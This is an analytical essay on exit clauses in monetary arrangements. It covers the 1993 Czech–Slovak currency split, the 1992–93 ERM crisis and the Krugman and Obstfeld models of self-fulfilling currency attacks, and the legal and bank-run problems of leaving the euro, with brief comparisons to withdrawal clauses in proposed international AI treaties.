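All four triggers were discretionary, and there was no notice period. A government could cite its own deficit or its own low reserves as grounds for leaving. The two states promised to exchange statistics, but they appointed nobody to certify that a condition had been met. The fourth condition let either side leave almost at will, since its three members could produce a deadlock by refusing to agree.

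The planned six months came from the two governments' promise to coordinate their policies so that none of the four exit conditions would occur before 30 June 1993. They also promised not to take unilateral steps that would destabilize the currency, and they could end the agreement at any time by mutual consent. The union therefore had no guaranteed minimum life, and either government could leave as soon as one of the conditions occurred.

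### The run on the crown

Foreign exchange reserves began to fall in November 1992, soon after the two leaders signed the agreement and in the month the federal parliament voted to dissolve the state. Fidrmuc and Horváth report that the decline continued through December and January.

People mostly feared a devaluation of the future Slovak currency. A Slovak with 100,000 crowns in a local bank could expect to get 100,000 Slovak crowns when the currencies separated. If the Slovak crown then lost a tenth of its value, the savings would be worth about 90,000 Czech crowns. Someone who moved the money to a Czech bank beforehand would still have 100,000 Czech crowns. While the union lasted, the transfer cost very little because it required no currency exchange. Many Slovak firms and individuals made such transfers in late 1992 and January 1993.

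Private purchases of foreign currency in Slovakia also rose by 1.1 billion crowns from 1991 to 1992, while those in the Czech Republic fell by 1.3 billion, according to *Exchange-Rate System Between the Czech and Slovak Republics* (Šmídková, 1994).

Firms could protect themselves by changing when they paid their bills. Slovak importers who owed money to Czech suppliers paid as soon as possible, before their own crowns lost value. Czech importers who owed money to Slovak suppliers delayed, hoping to pay later in a cheaper currency. Both choices left more money on the Czech side of the border. Firms also shipped goods early. In the last quarter of 1992, Czech exports to Slovakia were 25% higher than a year before, and Slovak exports to the Czech Republic were 16% higher.

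The federal central bank lent to Slovak banks to replace the money they were losing. In December 1992 alone, it lent them 24.7 billion crowns. After the new year, it became harder to offset the outflow this way.

The Independent's *Czechs and Slovaks split their currency* describes queues outside Slovak banks from early January, as people exchanged crowns for hard currency. Czech central bank reserves fell from $847 million to $482 million in the first three weeks of the year. Foreign commercial banks quoted a parallel exchange rate that reached 51.56 crowns to the dollar, 78% above the official rate. Between 13 and 28 January, foreign banks gradually stopped trading the crown, and they did not resume until March. Foreign suppliers began to demand immediate payment. The Slovak finance minister, Július Tóth, said that people at home and abroad no longer trusted the currency.

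The Czech preparations for leaving may have made things worse. In the summer of 1992, months before the agreement, the Czech side had secretly ordered 160 million adhesive stamps from the British printer De La Rue, to mark banknotes as Czech if the currencies had to separate quickly. De La Rue printed them in Colombia without telling the Czech side where. The planners feared that news of the stamps would start rumours, and that people would hoard the denominations that needed no stamp. The secret lasted until early January, when bank staff opened the boxes and began sticking stamps on notes. Surga writes that all the newspapers had the story by the next day.

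A government that expects a union to fail needs to prepare, and these stamps later made an orderly separation possible. But the news also showed anyone still holding crowns in Slovakia that the Czech side was ready to leave. The news cannot have started the run, because reserves had already been falling for two months.

### How the two sides separated

According to Fidrmuc and Horváth, the Czech government and central bank decided on 19 January to separate the currencies. In Surga's more cautious account, the central bank's board that day took note of a plan for the separation and approved a commission of officials from several ministries to organise it. The Czech and Slovak sides then agreed in secret talks to separate the currencies on 8 February.

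The timing suited the Czech central bank because cash in circulation peaks before Christmas and returns to the bank's vaults in January, so its staff had more notes to stamp by early February.

The public learned of the plan on 2 February, when both parliaments passed the necessary laws and Klaus spoke on Czech television. All payments between the republics stopped the next day, and the authorities tightened border controls to stop people carrying cash across. From Thursday 4 February to Sunday 7 February, people exchanged their old notes for stamped ones. Each person could exchange up to 4,000 crowns (about $140) in cash, which was less than an average month's pay in either republic. People had to deposit anything above that in an account or send it through the post as a money transfer. Business owners were exempt from the limit.

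The Czech government also restricted cash withdrawals from banks for seven days, except for wages. These limits covered the few days needed to leave the currency union, whereas Greece restricted withdrawals in 2015 to stay in the eurozone.

The two currencies became valid on 8 February. On the Czech side, staff had stamped the 100-, 500- and 1,000-crown notes. Smaller notes and coins, about 6% of the currency by value, circulated unmarked for some months. New notes had replaced the stamped ones by the end of August.

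Secrecy was possible partly because the agreement required no notice. Only two weeks passed between the Czech decision and the announcement, and payments stopped a day later. If the agreement had required four months' notice, as Finke proposes for an AI treaty, Slovak savers would have had until late May to move their deposits, and nearly all would have had reason to.

### Were any of the conditions met?

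Neither Šmídková nor Fidrmuc and Horváth report that either government formally invoked an exit condition or that anyone certified that a threshold had been crossed. The published record therefore doesn't establish that the triggers legally caused the exit. The two sides negotiated the date together, so they may have ended the agreement by mutual consent, which required no trigger.

The reserve condition was probably met on the Czech side. Czech imports from outside the former federation were worth about 252 billion crowns in 1992, or 21 billion a month, which is roughly $725 million at the official rate of about 29 crowns to the dollar. Czech reserves were above this level at the start of January and well below it three weeks later, at $482 million. The calculation is approximate, because imports fell in January and not all of them required convertible currency. But the reserves would have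 stayed above the threshold only if the relevant imports had been less than about two thirds of the 1992 monthly average.

Slovakia's 1992 deficit was 7.9 billion crowns, just under 7% of its revenue and within the budget condition's 10% limit. But the Slovak budget had depended on transfers from the Czech Republic through the federal system, and these ended with the federation. Šmídková calculates that without them, the 1992 deficit would have been 20.3 billion crowns, more than 17% of revenue. The actual 1993 deficit was at least 23 billion, and revenue would have had to double to keep that within the limit. No full-year figure existed in February, but anyone who knew the Slovak accounts could predict that this exit condition would be met if the union survived long enough.

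The evidence on capital transfers is weaker. Slovak savings at the end of 1992 were 188.6 billion crowns, 5% of which is 9.4 billion. Slovak banks borrowed far more than that in December, 24.7 billion, which suggests large outflows. However, they had long lent more than they collected in savings, so some of the borrowing may have had other causes. The agreement also doesn't make clear whether "total deposits" meant those of one republic or both. If both, the threshold would have been much higher.

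As for the Monetary Committee, neither account describes a formal deadlock.

### A condition that counted people's precautions

The capital-transfer condition was meant to protect the union's banks from speculation, but it measured transfers that fear of a break-up produced. Suppose deposits in the union total 400 billion crowns, so that the threshold is 20 billion, and savers who expect a separation move 12 billion to Czech banks. Another 8 billion in transfers would now allow either government to leave, even though nothing else about the economy has changed. Other savers who learn of the transfers have a stronger reason to move their own money, and the resulting run can create the legal ground for the separation they feared.

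The word "speculative" did little to prevent this. When a Slovak importer paid a Czech supplier two months early, the payment was for real goods, but it moved money into the Czech Republic just as a nervous saver's transfer did. A government could have classed such payments as speculation or as trade, depending on whether it wanted to leave the union.

The run also made two of the other exit conditions more likely to be met. The second condition was based on reserves, which fell as people bought dollars and foreign suppliers refused credit. And as Slovak banks lost deposits, they needed more loans from the central bank. The Monetary Committee had to decide how much to lend, and either side could leave if the committee failed to agree on certain subjects, including the volume of this lending. The Czech members had reason to limit the loans, since money lent to Slovak banks could flow straight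 back to Czech ones.

The budget condition was the only one savers could do little to trigger. Moving a deposit from Bratislava to Prague has little immediate effect on a government's deficit, so worried depositors could not have triggered it in a few weeks. A budget deficit is still not a good trigger, because governments control their own spending and can time it.

### Would the union have ended without the clauses?

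Fidrmuc and Horváth blame the collapse on the union's low credibility, a lack of political commitment, the low cost of leaving and the end of fiscal transfers, not on the exit conditions. A good deal of evidence supports their view.

The Czech and Slovak economies were diverging. In December 1992, unemployment was 10.4% in Slovakia and 2.6% in the Czech Republic, and few people moved between the two for work. Estimates of Czech transfers to Slovakia that year range from 4.4% to 8% of Slovak output. When the transfers stopped, Slovakia lost its main protection against the recession and had more to gain from a weaker currency of its own. It devalued by 10% in July 1993, five months after the currencies separated, so the savers who had expected a devaluation were right.

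Either government could also leave the currency union without losing access to the other's market, because the customs union and common labour market were agreed separately and continued after the currency union ended. Political commitment was weak from the beginning, as the early order for stamps suggests. Each member of the Monetary Committee worked for a national central bank, and nobody represented the union as a whole.

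The economic part of this explanation is less convincing than the political part. Fidrmuc and Horváth found that between 1960 and 1990, shocks to output and prices in the two economies were about as well matched as among the countries then most likely to adopt the euro first, though less so than in the core regions of Germany or the United States. From this and other tests, they conclude that Czechoslovakia qualified as an optimum currency area, a region that gains from sharing one currency. If so, economic differences alone did not cause the union to fail. Those differences also acted slowly, so they explain a separation within a year or two better than one within six weeks.

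Everyone expected the union to be short, which explains the speed. Šmídková treats the four conditions as one source of that expectation, because they showed that the governments were planning for an exit. This is plausible, but the effect of the conditions is hard to separate from that of everything else savers knew. The preamble described the arrangement as transitional, politicians spoke of six months, and by January the newspapers were reporting on the stamps.

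There is also little sign that people were watching the thresholds. The agreement did not appear in Slovakia's official collection of laws until 21 June 1993, more than four months after the union ended. The press may have reported the conditions earlier, but ordinary savers had no official figure showing how close transfers were to 5% of deposits. Slovaks seem to have moved their money because they expected a separation and a devaluation, however these came about legally.

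The union would therefore probably have failed without the clauses, perhaps almost as quickly. The case is good evidence that people act early when they expect an arrangement to end, but weak evidence that a numerical trigger alone causes a run. The clauses mattered more to the governments, because they gave a state wanting to leave several grounds for doing so at once. Economists have since modelled how expecting an exit can cause it, using Europe's fixed exchange rates as their main example.

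### The costs, and the system that replaced the union

Trade between the two republics fell by about a quarter in 1993. Output fell by about 1% in the Czech Republic and 4% in Slovakia, and both economies grew again in 1994. Fidrmuc and Horváth consider these costs relatively small and note that much of the lost trade went to other countries.

It is hard to say how much of the damage came from ending the common currency. In the month the state divided, both republics introduced value added tax, which temporarily reduced transactions of every kind. Slovakia also lost its transfers. Šmídková argues that the monetary separation did not cause the fall in trade, and that a slower separation might have exhausted the reserves.

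Slovakia bore more of the costs of the separation. Czech reserves recovered soon afterwards and reached $3.8 billion by the end of 1993, when Slovakia had only $449 million. The Slovak central bank had to ration its foreign currency. From 2 February 1993, it postponed some payments for imports, which Biatec (1993), a Slovak banking journal, credits with a short-term improvement in the balance of payments. Slovak prices rose by about 23% that year, and the National Bank of Slovakia lists the devaluation among the causes, along with the tax reform and new social insurance contributions. But Czech prices rose by almost 21% without a devaluation, so the devaluation can't have been the main cause.

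Trade might have fallen further if firms had needed dollars or German marks to pay each other. Under a payments agreement that began in February 1993, they could keep paying in their own currencies. Suppose a Slovak importer bought goods worth 100 Czech crowns when the exchange rate was 1.10 Slovak crowns to one Czech crown:

1. The importer paid 110 Slovak crowns through a Slovak bank.
2. The Slovak central bank recorded the payment and informed the Czech central bank.
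3. The Czech central bank credited 100 Czech crowns to the exporter's bank.

The two central banks recorded payments between the countries in a running balance instead of sending money across the border. They kept the balance in ECU, the European currency unit that preceded the euro, and settled it monthly. A country that bought more than it sold could owe the other up to 130 million ECU, and had to pay anything above that in convertible currency within a month. The governments guaranteed the accounts, so they, rather than private banks, carried most of the risk.

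The credit also replaced a small part of the lost transfers. In 1993, Slovakia was the debtor, and the system reduced its budget deficit from 28.5 billion crowns to 23 billion, at the expense of the Czech budget. In 1994, the imbalance reversed after Slovakia introduced trade barriers, and the Czech Republic had to pay 12.2 billion Czech crowns above its credit limit. The system was still operating in early 1995.

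Debts from before the separation went through a special "old account" at a fixed rate of one to one, to prevent disputes over which crown a debtor owed. When Slovakia devalued in July 1993, only the ordinary account's rate changed, and firms soon found a way to profit from the difference. A Slovak firm would pay 1 million Slovak crowns to a Czech partner, supposedly to settle an old debt, and the partner would receive 1 million Czech crowns. The firm would then say that the payment had been a mistake. The partner would return the money through the ordinary account, where 1 million Czech crowns became 1.1 million Slovak crowns, giving the firm a profit of 100,000 Slovak crowns.

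## Fixed exchange rates in Europe: why an exit option can bring on the exit

The European Monetary System (EMS) began in 1979 as an agreement among members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, to keep their exchange rates within narrow bands. Its Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) fixed the rates. A member under economic stress could realign, which usually meant devaluing its currency to a lower rate while staying in the system. Realignment was an escape clause with a discretionary trigger, because a government could ask for it without meeting a numerical threshold.

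Czech and Slovak savers in 1993 fled a currency union that everyone expected to end. The ERM is a harder case because some of the exchange rates that speculators attacked in 1992 and 1993 looked sustainable. Economists disagree about whether the option to devalue helped to cause the devaluations.

### The crisis of 1992–93

On 2 June 1992, Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the path to a single European currency. The next day, France announced its own referendum to try to restore confidence, but French opinion then moved against the treaty too. Over the summer, investors grew less sure that governments would keep defending their exchange rates.

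| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September 1992 | Finland lets its currency float, leaving the market to set its price |
| 16 September 1992 | Britain and Italy leave the ERM on "Black Wednesday"; Spain devalues at about the same time |
| 20 September 1992 | French voters narrowly approve the treaty |
| 19 November 1992 | Sweden lets its currency float |
| August 1993 | ERM members widen the bands, for most currencies from 2.25% to 15% either side of the central rate |

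Finland and Sweden, which were outside the ERM, had each fixed their currency to the ECU on their own, partly to show that they were ready to join the European Community. *The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld 1994) uses Sweden to show how a government decides when to give up a fixed exchange rate.

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, began raising interest rates on 24 July. During the first big attack, in late August and early September, it borrowed foreign currency to sell, and by 16 September it had raised its overnight lending rate to 500% a year. The defence worked. Swedish politicians agreed on spending cuts, interest rates fell and the reserves recovered. When speculators returned in November, the Riksbank raised rates much less. It sold more than 160 billion kronor worth of foreign currency in six days and then let the krona float.

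Obstfeld argues that these losses were a symptom of the krona's weakness, not the cause of its fall. Sweden could borrow reserves, and had already borrowed so much that its reserves minus borrowing were arguably below zero by the end of November. The government was no longer willing to accept the economic harm of defending the exchange rate. Unemployment had averaged 2.4% from 1982 to 1991 and reached 5.3% in 1992, the budget had gone from surplus to a deficit of 7.1% of output, and the banks could not withstand high interest rates.

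Sweden also had less to gain from keeping its exchange rate fixed once Britain and Italy had left the ERM, because doing so would prove little more to the European Community. Each departure thus gave the remaining countries less reason to keep their own rates fixed.

### When investors must run on a known threshold

The standard model of a currency crisis has an automatic trigger. In Paul Krugman's 1979 version, a central bank defends a fixed exchange rate, or peg, until its foreign reserves run out, and then lets the currency float. Flood and Kramer (1996) credit Flood and Garber's 1984 paper with showing that such a peg ends in a final attack on the reserves. The derivation below follows Flood and Garber's linear version, which Obstfeld's *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1984) also uses.

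Suppose a central bank creates an extra μ of domestic credit each month, perhaps by lending to a government in deficit. People do not want to hold the extra money at the fixed exchange rate, so they exchange it for foreign currency, and reserves fall by μ a month. The bank stops defending the rate when reserves reach a floor, F. If reserves start at R and nobody acts early, this happens after (R − F)/μ months.

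People hold less money when they expect it to lose value. If S is the price of foreign currency, their demand for money is

money demand = a₀ × S − a₁ × (expected monthly rise in S)

While everyone expects the peg to hold, the second term is zero. After the float, the money supply keeps growing by μ a month, so S rises by μ/a₀ a month. People then want to hold a₁ × μ/a₀ less money than before. The run happens when they all use this excess money at once to buy reserves from the central bank.

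The run has to come at the moment when it takes reserves exactly to the floor. Reserves after T months are R − μT, so

R − μT = F + a₁μ/a₀

T = (R − F)/μ − a₁/a₀

In an example with R = 100, μ = 5, F = 20 and a₁/a₀ = 4 months, reserves would reach the floor in month 16 if nobody acted early. The run comes in month 12, when reserves are still 40, and immediately cuts them to 20.

To see why investors choose month 12, suppose people hold 400 of money while the peg lasts and the fixed price of foreign currency is 1. If investors all ran in month 8, the price would settle at 0.95, so they would have overpaid. If they all waited until month 16, the price would jump to 1.05, and anyone who had bought just before the jump would make a 5% profit. Investors who foresee that profit buy earlier, and others buy earlier still. In month 12 the price after the run is exactly 1, so nobody loses by joining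 the run or could have gained by buying before it.

A central bank might hope to avoid trouble by giving up while it still has plenty of reserves. The formula shows what happens instead:

| Floor (F) | Floor reached if nobody runs | Run comes | Reserves before and after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 20 | Month 16 | 20 → 0 |
| 20 | Month 16 | Month 12 | 40 → 20 |
| 40 | Month 12 | Month 8 | 60 → 40 |

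Raising the floor saves reserves, but it moves the run and the natural end date earlier by the same number of months. The run still comes four months before the natural end date, because that lead depends only on a₁/a₀, which measures how readily people give up money they expect to lose value. A faster drain makes the run larger without changing the lead. With μ = 10 and a floor of 20, the run comes in month 4 and takes reserves from 60 to 20.

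The same logic applies to physical goods. Krugman adapted his model from work by Salant and Henderson on governments that hold down the price of gold by selling from a stockpile. As the stockpile shrinks, the price that gold would fetch without the government's sales rises. Once that price reaches the official price, speculators buy the rest of the stockpile.

The model has serious faults as a description of Europe in 1992. Sweden's borrowing shows that a government with good credit need not have a fixed floor for its reserves. *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* (Flood, Garber and Kramer, 1995) adds that central banks usually sterilise attacks by putting back into the economy the money that speculators hand over for reserves, so the money supply doesn't shrink as the standard model requires. The model is more useful for the narrower question of what people do when they know a threshold in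 advance and can see the measured quantity approaching it.

### A run on a peg that could have lasted

The steady drain makes the end of the peg certain in that model. Obstfeld's 1984 paper also considers a central bank with no such drain, whose credit fluctuates around a constant level, so its reserves would never reach the floor by themselves.

If people expect the same careful policy to continue after a run, they have no reason to start one. Suppose reserves in the example are steady at 35 and the floor is 20. A run would reduce the money supply by 15, and the price of foreign currency would fall from 1 to about 0.96, so everyone who joined the run would lose money.

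But people may think a government without reserves would start printing money to finance itself. If they expect credit to grow by 5 a month after a run, the price would rise to about 1.01 and joining the run would be profitable. The peg could last forever if nobody ran, but each saver who expects the others to run does better by running too. Obstfeld shows that several different expectations about the chance of a run can each be rational in such an economy.

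The peg, the reserves and the floor are the same in both cases, which differ only in what people expect the government to do after the peg ends. This result gives drafters a reason to specify what happens after an exit.

### How expectations move a discretionary trigger

When a government may devalue whenever it chooses, investors have no published floor to watch. They have to guess how much strain the government will tolerate, and their guesses can change how much it will tolerate. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) models this effect using wages.

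Workers and employers agree on wages in advance. If they expect a devaluation, which would raise prices, they agree on higher wages. If the government then keeps the exchange rate fixed, labour costs firms too much and employment falls. The government sees the latest economic shock before it decides, but the people setting wages do not. It devalues when

B(φ + k + u)² ≥ c

- φ is the devaluation that people expect.
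- k is a standing distortion that keeps employment below the government's target even in normal times.
- u is the shock, which is positive when it reduces employment.
- B measures how much of the resulting harm a devaluation would avoid.
- c is the political cost of devaluing, which falls on the government.

B and k meant something else in Rosendorff and Milner's model, whose penalty k corresponds to c here.

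Let B = 1, k = 1 and c = 9. The government then devalues when φ + k + u reaches 3. It tolerates shocks of up to 2 if nobody expects a devaluation, but no positive shock if people expect a devaluation of 2. Its preferences and the political cost are the same in both cases.

People will not keep an expectation that repeatedly turns out wrong, so φ must also equal the average devaluation that follows from it. A simplified version of the model shows how two values of φ can meet this condition. Suppose the shock is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a government that devalues does so by enough to remove the whole employment gap, φ + k + u.

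| Expected devaluation (φ) | Shock (u) | Gap | Harm from holding the rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Holds |
| 0 | +1 | 2 | 4 | Holds |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | Holds |
| 2 | +1 | 4 | 16 | Devalues by 4 |

In the first two rows the government never devalues, so people were right to expect no devaluation. In the last two it devalues by 4 half the time, so people were right to expect an average devaluation of 2. Economists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, and nothing in the economy determines which one occurs.

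An escape clause can do harm in years when nobody uses it. In the third row, the government holds the exchange rate, but the employment gap is 2, when it would have been 0 if nobody had feared a devaluation. Obstfeld thinks this probably describes Italy around 1990, when the exchange rate was stable but unemployment and interest rates were persistently high.

Fear of a devaluation can make one more likely through government debt as well as through wages. In the 1994 paper, Obstfeld models a government with debts to refinance. Investors who fear a devaluation demand higher interest, which adds to the debt. The larger debt makes devaluing more attractive, because it reduces the real value of what the government owes. A government with mostly long-term debt is less exposed, since it has less to refinance while investors are nervous.

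Rosendorff and Milner treated the right penalty as enough to make an escape clause work. In Obstfeld's model, the right penalty is necessary but not sufficient, because the same penalty c can produce either a good or a bad outcome.

### How a binding clause can do better

Obstfeld also considers a clause that specifies in advance how large a shock must be before the government may devalue, and requires it to keep the rate fixed otherwise. He finds that a well-designed clause can often do better than either a completely rigid peg or full discretion. It lets the government respond to severe shocks and gives people less reason to expect devaluation in ordinary years.

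If the clause in the example above allows devaluation only when the shock u is greater than 2, the government has to hold the rate when the shock is +1, whatever people fear. Anyone who expected an average devaluation of 2 would be wrong, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

For four imaginary economies, Obstfeld calculates each arrangement's loss compared with an ideal policy that a government could follow only if it could bind itself completely. A loss of 26% means the arrangement does as badly as the ideal policy would if shocks were typically 26% larger. "Accommodating" describes a government quick to devalue to protect employment.

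| Economy | Rigid peg | Full discretion | Best escape clause | Same clause, left to the government, with worse expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small distortion, less accommodating | 41% | 32% | 26% | Does not arise |
| Small distortion, very accommodating | 216% | 489% | 137% | 150% |
| Larger distortion, very accommodating | 216% | 1,066% | 190% | 265% |
| Larger distortion, fairly accommodating | 100% | 336% | 87% | 240% or 329% |

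The 1,066% comes from applying Obstfeld's formula to a case for which he gives no figure. The best clause does better than both alternatives in every row. But when a government applies the clause at its own discretion, worse expectations can make it much more harmful than a rigid peg. In the last row, the possible gain over a rigid peg is 13 percentage points and the possible loss is 229. These figures depend on the shocks Obstfeld assumes, so the exact size of the gap matters less than the fact that the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

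The main difficulty with a binding clause is enforcement. As Obstfeld points out, a government that cannot credibly promise to keep its exchange rate fixed may not be able to credibly promise to obey the clause either. Someone outside the government would also have to measure the shock, or the government could exaggerate it.

The central bank's reserve floor was also a binding rule, but it still produced a run because savers who buy foreign currency reduce the reserves and bring the floor closer. Wage-setters, by contrast, cannot change u. A binding trigger therefore protects an agreement from self-fulfilling fears only if the people who fear the exit cannot change the quantity it measures. The Czech–Slovak threshold for capital transfers was not binding, since it left the decision to the governments, and savers' own precautionary transfers counted toward it.

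### Did fundamentals or expectations cause the crisis?

"Fundamentals" are the economic conditions, such as inflation, debt and unemployment, that determine whether a fixed exchange rate can last. One view is that speculators in 1992 merely recognised that the fundamentals were bad. Another is that at least some of the fixed rates would have survived if speculators had not expected them to fall.

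Obstfeld leans towards the second view in his 1994 paper. He accepts that Italy's public finances were incompatible with a fixed rate in the long run, but notes that the attacks spread to countries in very different circumstances, including some with apparently sustainable rates. Investors also seem to have had little warning. A German who kept money in one-month sterling deposits from October 1990 to October 1992 earned 1.7% a year in marks, while similar German deposits paid 9.6%. The return on Swedish krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 was slightly below zero.

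These returns show that interest rates had not compensated investors for their losses, but investors may still have seen the risk. Even those who correctly saw a small chance of devaluation would have lost money when it happened.

Statistical comparisons also gave the expectations view some support. Budget deficits, inflation and credit growth differed from their levels in calmer periods before attacks on currencies outside the ERM, as the reserve model would suggest, but differed little before attacks on currencies inside it.

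Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, accepts that governments weigh the advantages and drawbacks of keeping a fixed exchange rate, but disputes that this makes the timing of a crisis arbitrary. He argues that Obstfeld and others reached that conclusion by leaving out any predictable worsening of the economic fundamentals.

In his simplified model, a government weighs the harm from keeping its fixed rate against the loss of reputation, C, from abandoning it. The harm grows with the gap between the fixed rate and the rate the government would prefer, and grows faster if investors expect a devaluation. Suppose the harm is the square of the gap when they expect none, and the square of twice the gap when they do. With C = 9, the government abandons the rate even without an attack once the gap exceeds 3, but an attack can force it to do so once the gap exceeds 1.5. Between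 1.5 and 3, the government keeps the rate only if investors expect it to.

Suppose the gap starts at zero and everyone knows it grows by 0.1 a month. The rate cannot survive much beyond month 30. Investors will therefore attack just before then, which gives others a reason to attack earlier, and so on. As in the reserve model, the crisis comes as soon as an attack can succeed, which here is about month 15. Krugman adds that a large speculator such as George Soros could speed this up by starting the attack alone.

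He makes this argument less firmly when the future of the fundamentals is uncertain. He also concedes that it fails for one of Obstfeld's models, in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld 1995), because the expectations that matter there are already built into wages. Nobody in that model gains by looking more than one period ahead, so the chain of earlier and earlier attacks never starts.

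Krugman argues that to show Britain's ERM crisis of September 1992 was self-fulfilling, one would have to show that a similar speculative attack several months earlier would also have worked. Otherwise the attack may simply have come as soon as conditions allowed. Many people would say that Britain would have stayed in the ERM that month without the attack, but that could be true even if the exchange rate was already doomed, since an attack also brings down a doomed rate. He thinks it is generally very hard to tell an avoidable crisis from one that reasonable worries about the future made inevitable.

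Sweden offers an imperfect version of this test, because speculators attacked it twice. The September attack failed and the November one succeeded, so something had changed in between, as Krugman's account requires. Speculators may have attacked again because Sweden had become more vulnerable, but earlier attacks had caused much of that change. The September defence had used up the government's tolerance for high interest rates, and the attacks on Britain and Italy had reduced the benefit of keeping the peg.

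Part of the disagreement concerns what counts as a fundamental. *Currency Crises*, a review of the theory, counts unemployment, the health of the banks and even a government's reputation. It concludes that the reserve model helps to explain how an attack unfolds, but that the escape-clause approach is also needed to explain why the crises of the 1990s happened. This seems right for Sweden, which could borrow reserves but lacked the political support to keep defending its exchange rate.

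### What each answer implies for drafting a clause

If fundamentals decide the timing, rewording the clause will do little while conditions keep getting worse. Members would do better to adjust the limits before the gap is large enough for an attack to succeed. They should also expect a run well before any published threshold would be met, and plan for that earlier date.

If expectations alone can cause an exit, the terms of the clause matter more. One remedy is a larger political penalty for using it. In the example with two shocks, increasing c from 9 to 17 removes the bad equilibrium, because the harm from holding the rate never exceeds 16. But a government that nobody doubts must then endure shocks of up to about 3.1, instead of 2, before it devalues. Obstfeld suggests that where the danger of bad expectations is serious, it may be best to make the penalty for devaluing prohibitive.

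Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz, whose work Krugman discusses, went further and argued that countries could not combine fixed exchange rates with free movement of capital. They saw monetary union and capital controls as the only lasting alternatives to floating. Krugman objects that self-fulfilling attacks are possible only under certain conditions, so a rate can be safe without monetary union or capital controls if it is close to the right level and the government would lose a lot by abandoning it.

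In August 1993 the ERM's members chose another remedy and widened the bands to 15% on either side. With a narrow band, someone who sold a weak currency at the bottom of its range risked little, because it could hardly rise and might fall a long way. In the wider band, the currency could fall without a formal devaluation and then recover, so speculators could lose heavily. The members kept the agreement by relaxing it for everyone, but they gave up most of the discipline that the fixed rates had provided.

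The AI treaty drafts by MIRI, Finke, and Miotti and Wasil have discretionary withdrawal clauses, so Obstfeld's model is the closer comparison. A government that expects its rival to leave may find it harder to stay, much as φ makes it harder to hold an exchange rate, and its own preparations may alarm the rival. This would probably happen more slowly than a currency crisis, because speculators can sell a currency within minutes, whereas even the fastest frontier data centre took months to build. The other members would then have time to reassure a nervous government, if they could see what it was building.

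## The euro: a currency union with no exit clause

Eleven members of the European Union adopted the euro in 1999. Its founders listed no grounds for leaving, whereas the Czech–Slovak agreement of 1992 had listed four for leaving its common currency. During the Greek debt crisis of 2010–2015, savers feared that Greece would leave the euro anyway, and many moved their money.

### The law on leaving

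For most of the EU's history, its treaties had no provision for leaving the Union either. Athanassiou (2009), then a lawyer at the European Central Bank (ECB), reports three explanations in *Withdrawal and Expulsion from the EU and EMU*. The drafters didn't want to cast doubt on the members' commitment, they thought an exit clause might make exit more likely, and they would have had to work out the consequences. Working out the consequences of leaving the euro is an enormous task. A departing state would need a new currency and would reclaim its central bank's share of the ECB's capital and reserves. Foreign courts would have to decide whether debts in euros had become debts in the new currency.

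The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, added a right to leave the European Union. Under Article 50 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a departing state notifies the European Council of national leaders and negotiates the terms of its exit. If the two sides reach no agreement, the EU treaties stop applying to the state two years after it gives notice, unless the state and all the other leaders agree to extend the period. Article 50 contains nothing about the euro.

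Athanassiou considers two readings of this omission. The first is that the right to leave the euro is part of the right to leave the Union, so a state could drop the currency by its own decision, although the treaties describe its adoption as irrevocable. The second is that the drafters never meant to allow withdrawal from the euro, so a state would need its partners' agreement. Euro members would then find it harder to leave than other EU members, which would give countries a reason to put off joining the currency. He finds both readings unsatisfactory and wants the treaty to require a negotiated exit.

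He is firmer about a state dropping the euro while staying in the Union, which he considers legally inconceivable. Helmut Siekmann, whose conclusions appear in IMFS's *Working Paper on the legal questions of replacing or supplementing the euro* (2016), goes further and argues that neither the EU's institutions nor the other members could permit a state to leave the euro. The members could presumably still rewrite the treaties by unanimous consent.

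A government could still leave the euro by passing a law to create a new currency and fighting the legal dispute afterwards, but, as Euromoney's *Can Greece abandon the euro without quitting the EU?* points out, it would risk losing in the EU's court. If it left lawfully, using Article 50, it might have to announce its departure two years ahead, which would give savers all that time to move their money.

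### Why preparing to leave could cause a bank run

Eichengreen (2007), in *The Breakup of the Euro Area*, thought it unlikely that any member would leave within ten years, partly because the practical obstacles were so large. The later book version, Eichengreen (2010), explains how preparing for an exit could cause a financial collapse:

1. A government that wants a cheaper currency converts wages and pensions into it. It then has to convert mortgages too, because people who earn a falling currency can't easily repay euros. Banks that receive the new currency on their loans can't pay out euros to depositors, so the government converts deposits as well, and then its own debt.
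2. Parliament debates the law in public, while banks rewrite software, reprogram cash machines and distribute notes.
3. Savers expect their euros to become a weaker currency and move them to banks in other euro countries. Investors sell the government's bonds.
4. The ECB is unlikely to lend freely to the banks of a country that is debating exit, and a government already short of money can't rescue them.

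Joining the euro carried no such danger. The founding members announced in 1998 the rates at which they would lock their currencies, so nobody could profit by guessing them. A state that leaves to devalue can't make a similar promise.

The Czechs and Slovaks managed their separation with two weeks of secrecy, but Eichengreen doubts that a euro member could do the same. The two countries already had capital controls, their banks were rudimentary, and trading in newly privatised shares began only months after the split. Their old currency also disappeared, whereas the euro would survive a member's departure, so people could keep their notes at home and spend them abroad later.

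The argument applies to a country whose new currency people expect to lose value. Eichengreen also imagines Germany leaving because it finds the ECB too tolerant of inflation. In that case savers would probably move money into German banks, and the run would do little to deter the government from leaving.

According to Euromoney's *What would trigger a Greek euro exit?*, Paul Krugman asked in April 2010 what would happen if a government default caused bank runs even without an exit. A government whose banks had already collapsed would have less to lose by leaving the euro.

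Such a run can start without any announcement, because savers have reason to move their money even if they think exit is unlikely or unlawful. Suppose someone has €100,000 in an Athens bank and thinks there is a 1% chance that Greece will leave within a year, after which the new currency would lose 40% of its value. The expected loss is €400, while a transfer to another euro country costs a few euros at most. If the chance rises to 10%, the expected loss is €4,000, and the bank would have to pay about four percentage points more interest to keep the deposit.

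### The first Greek run, 2010–2012

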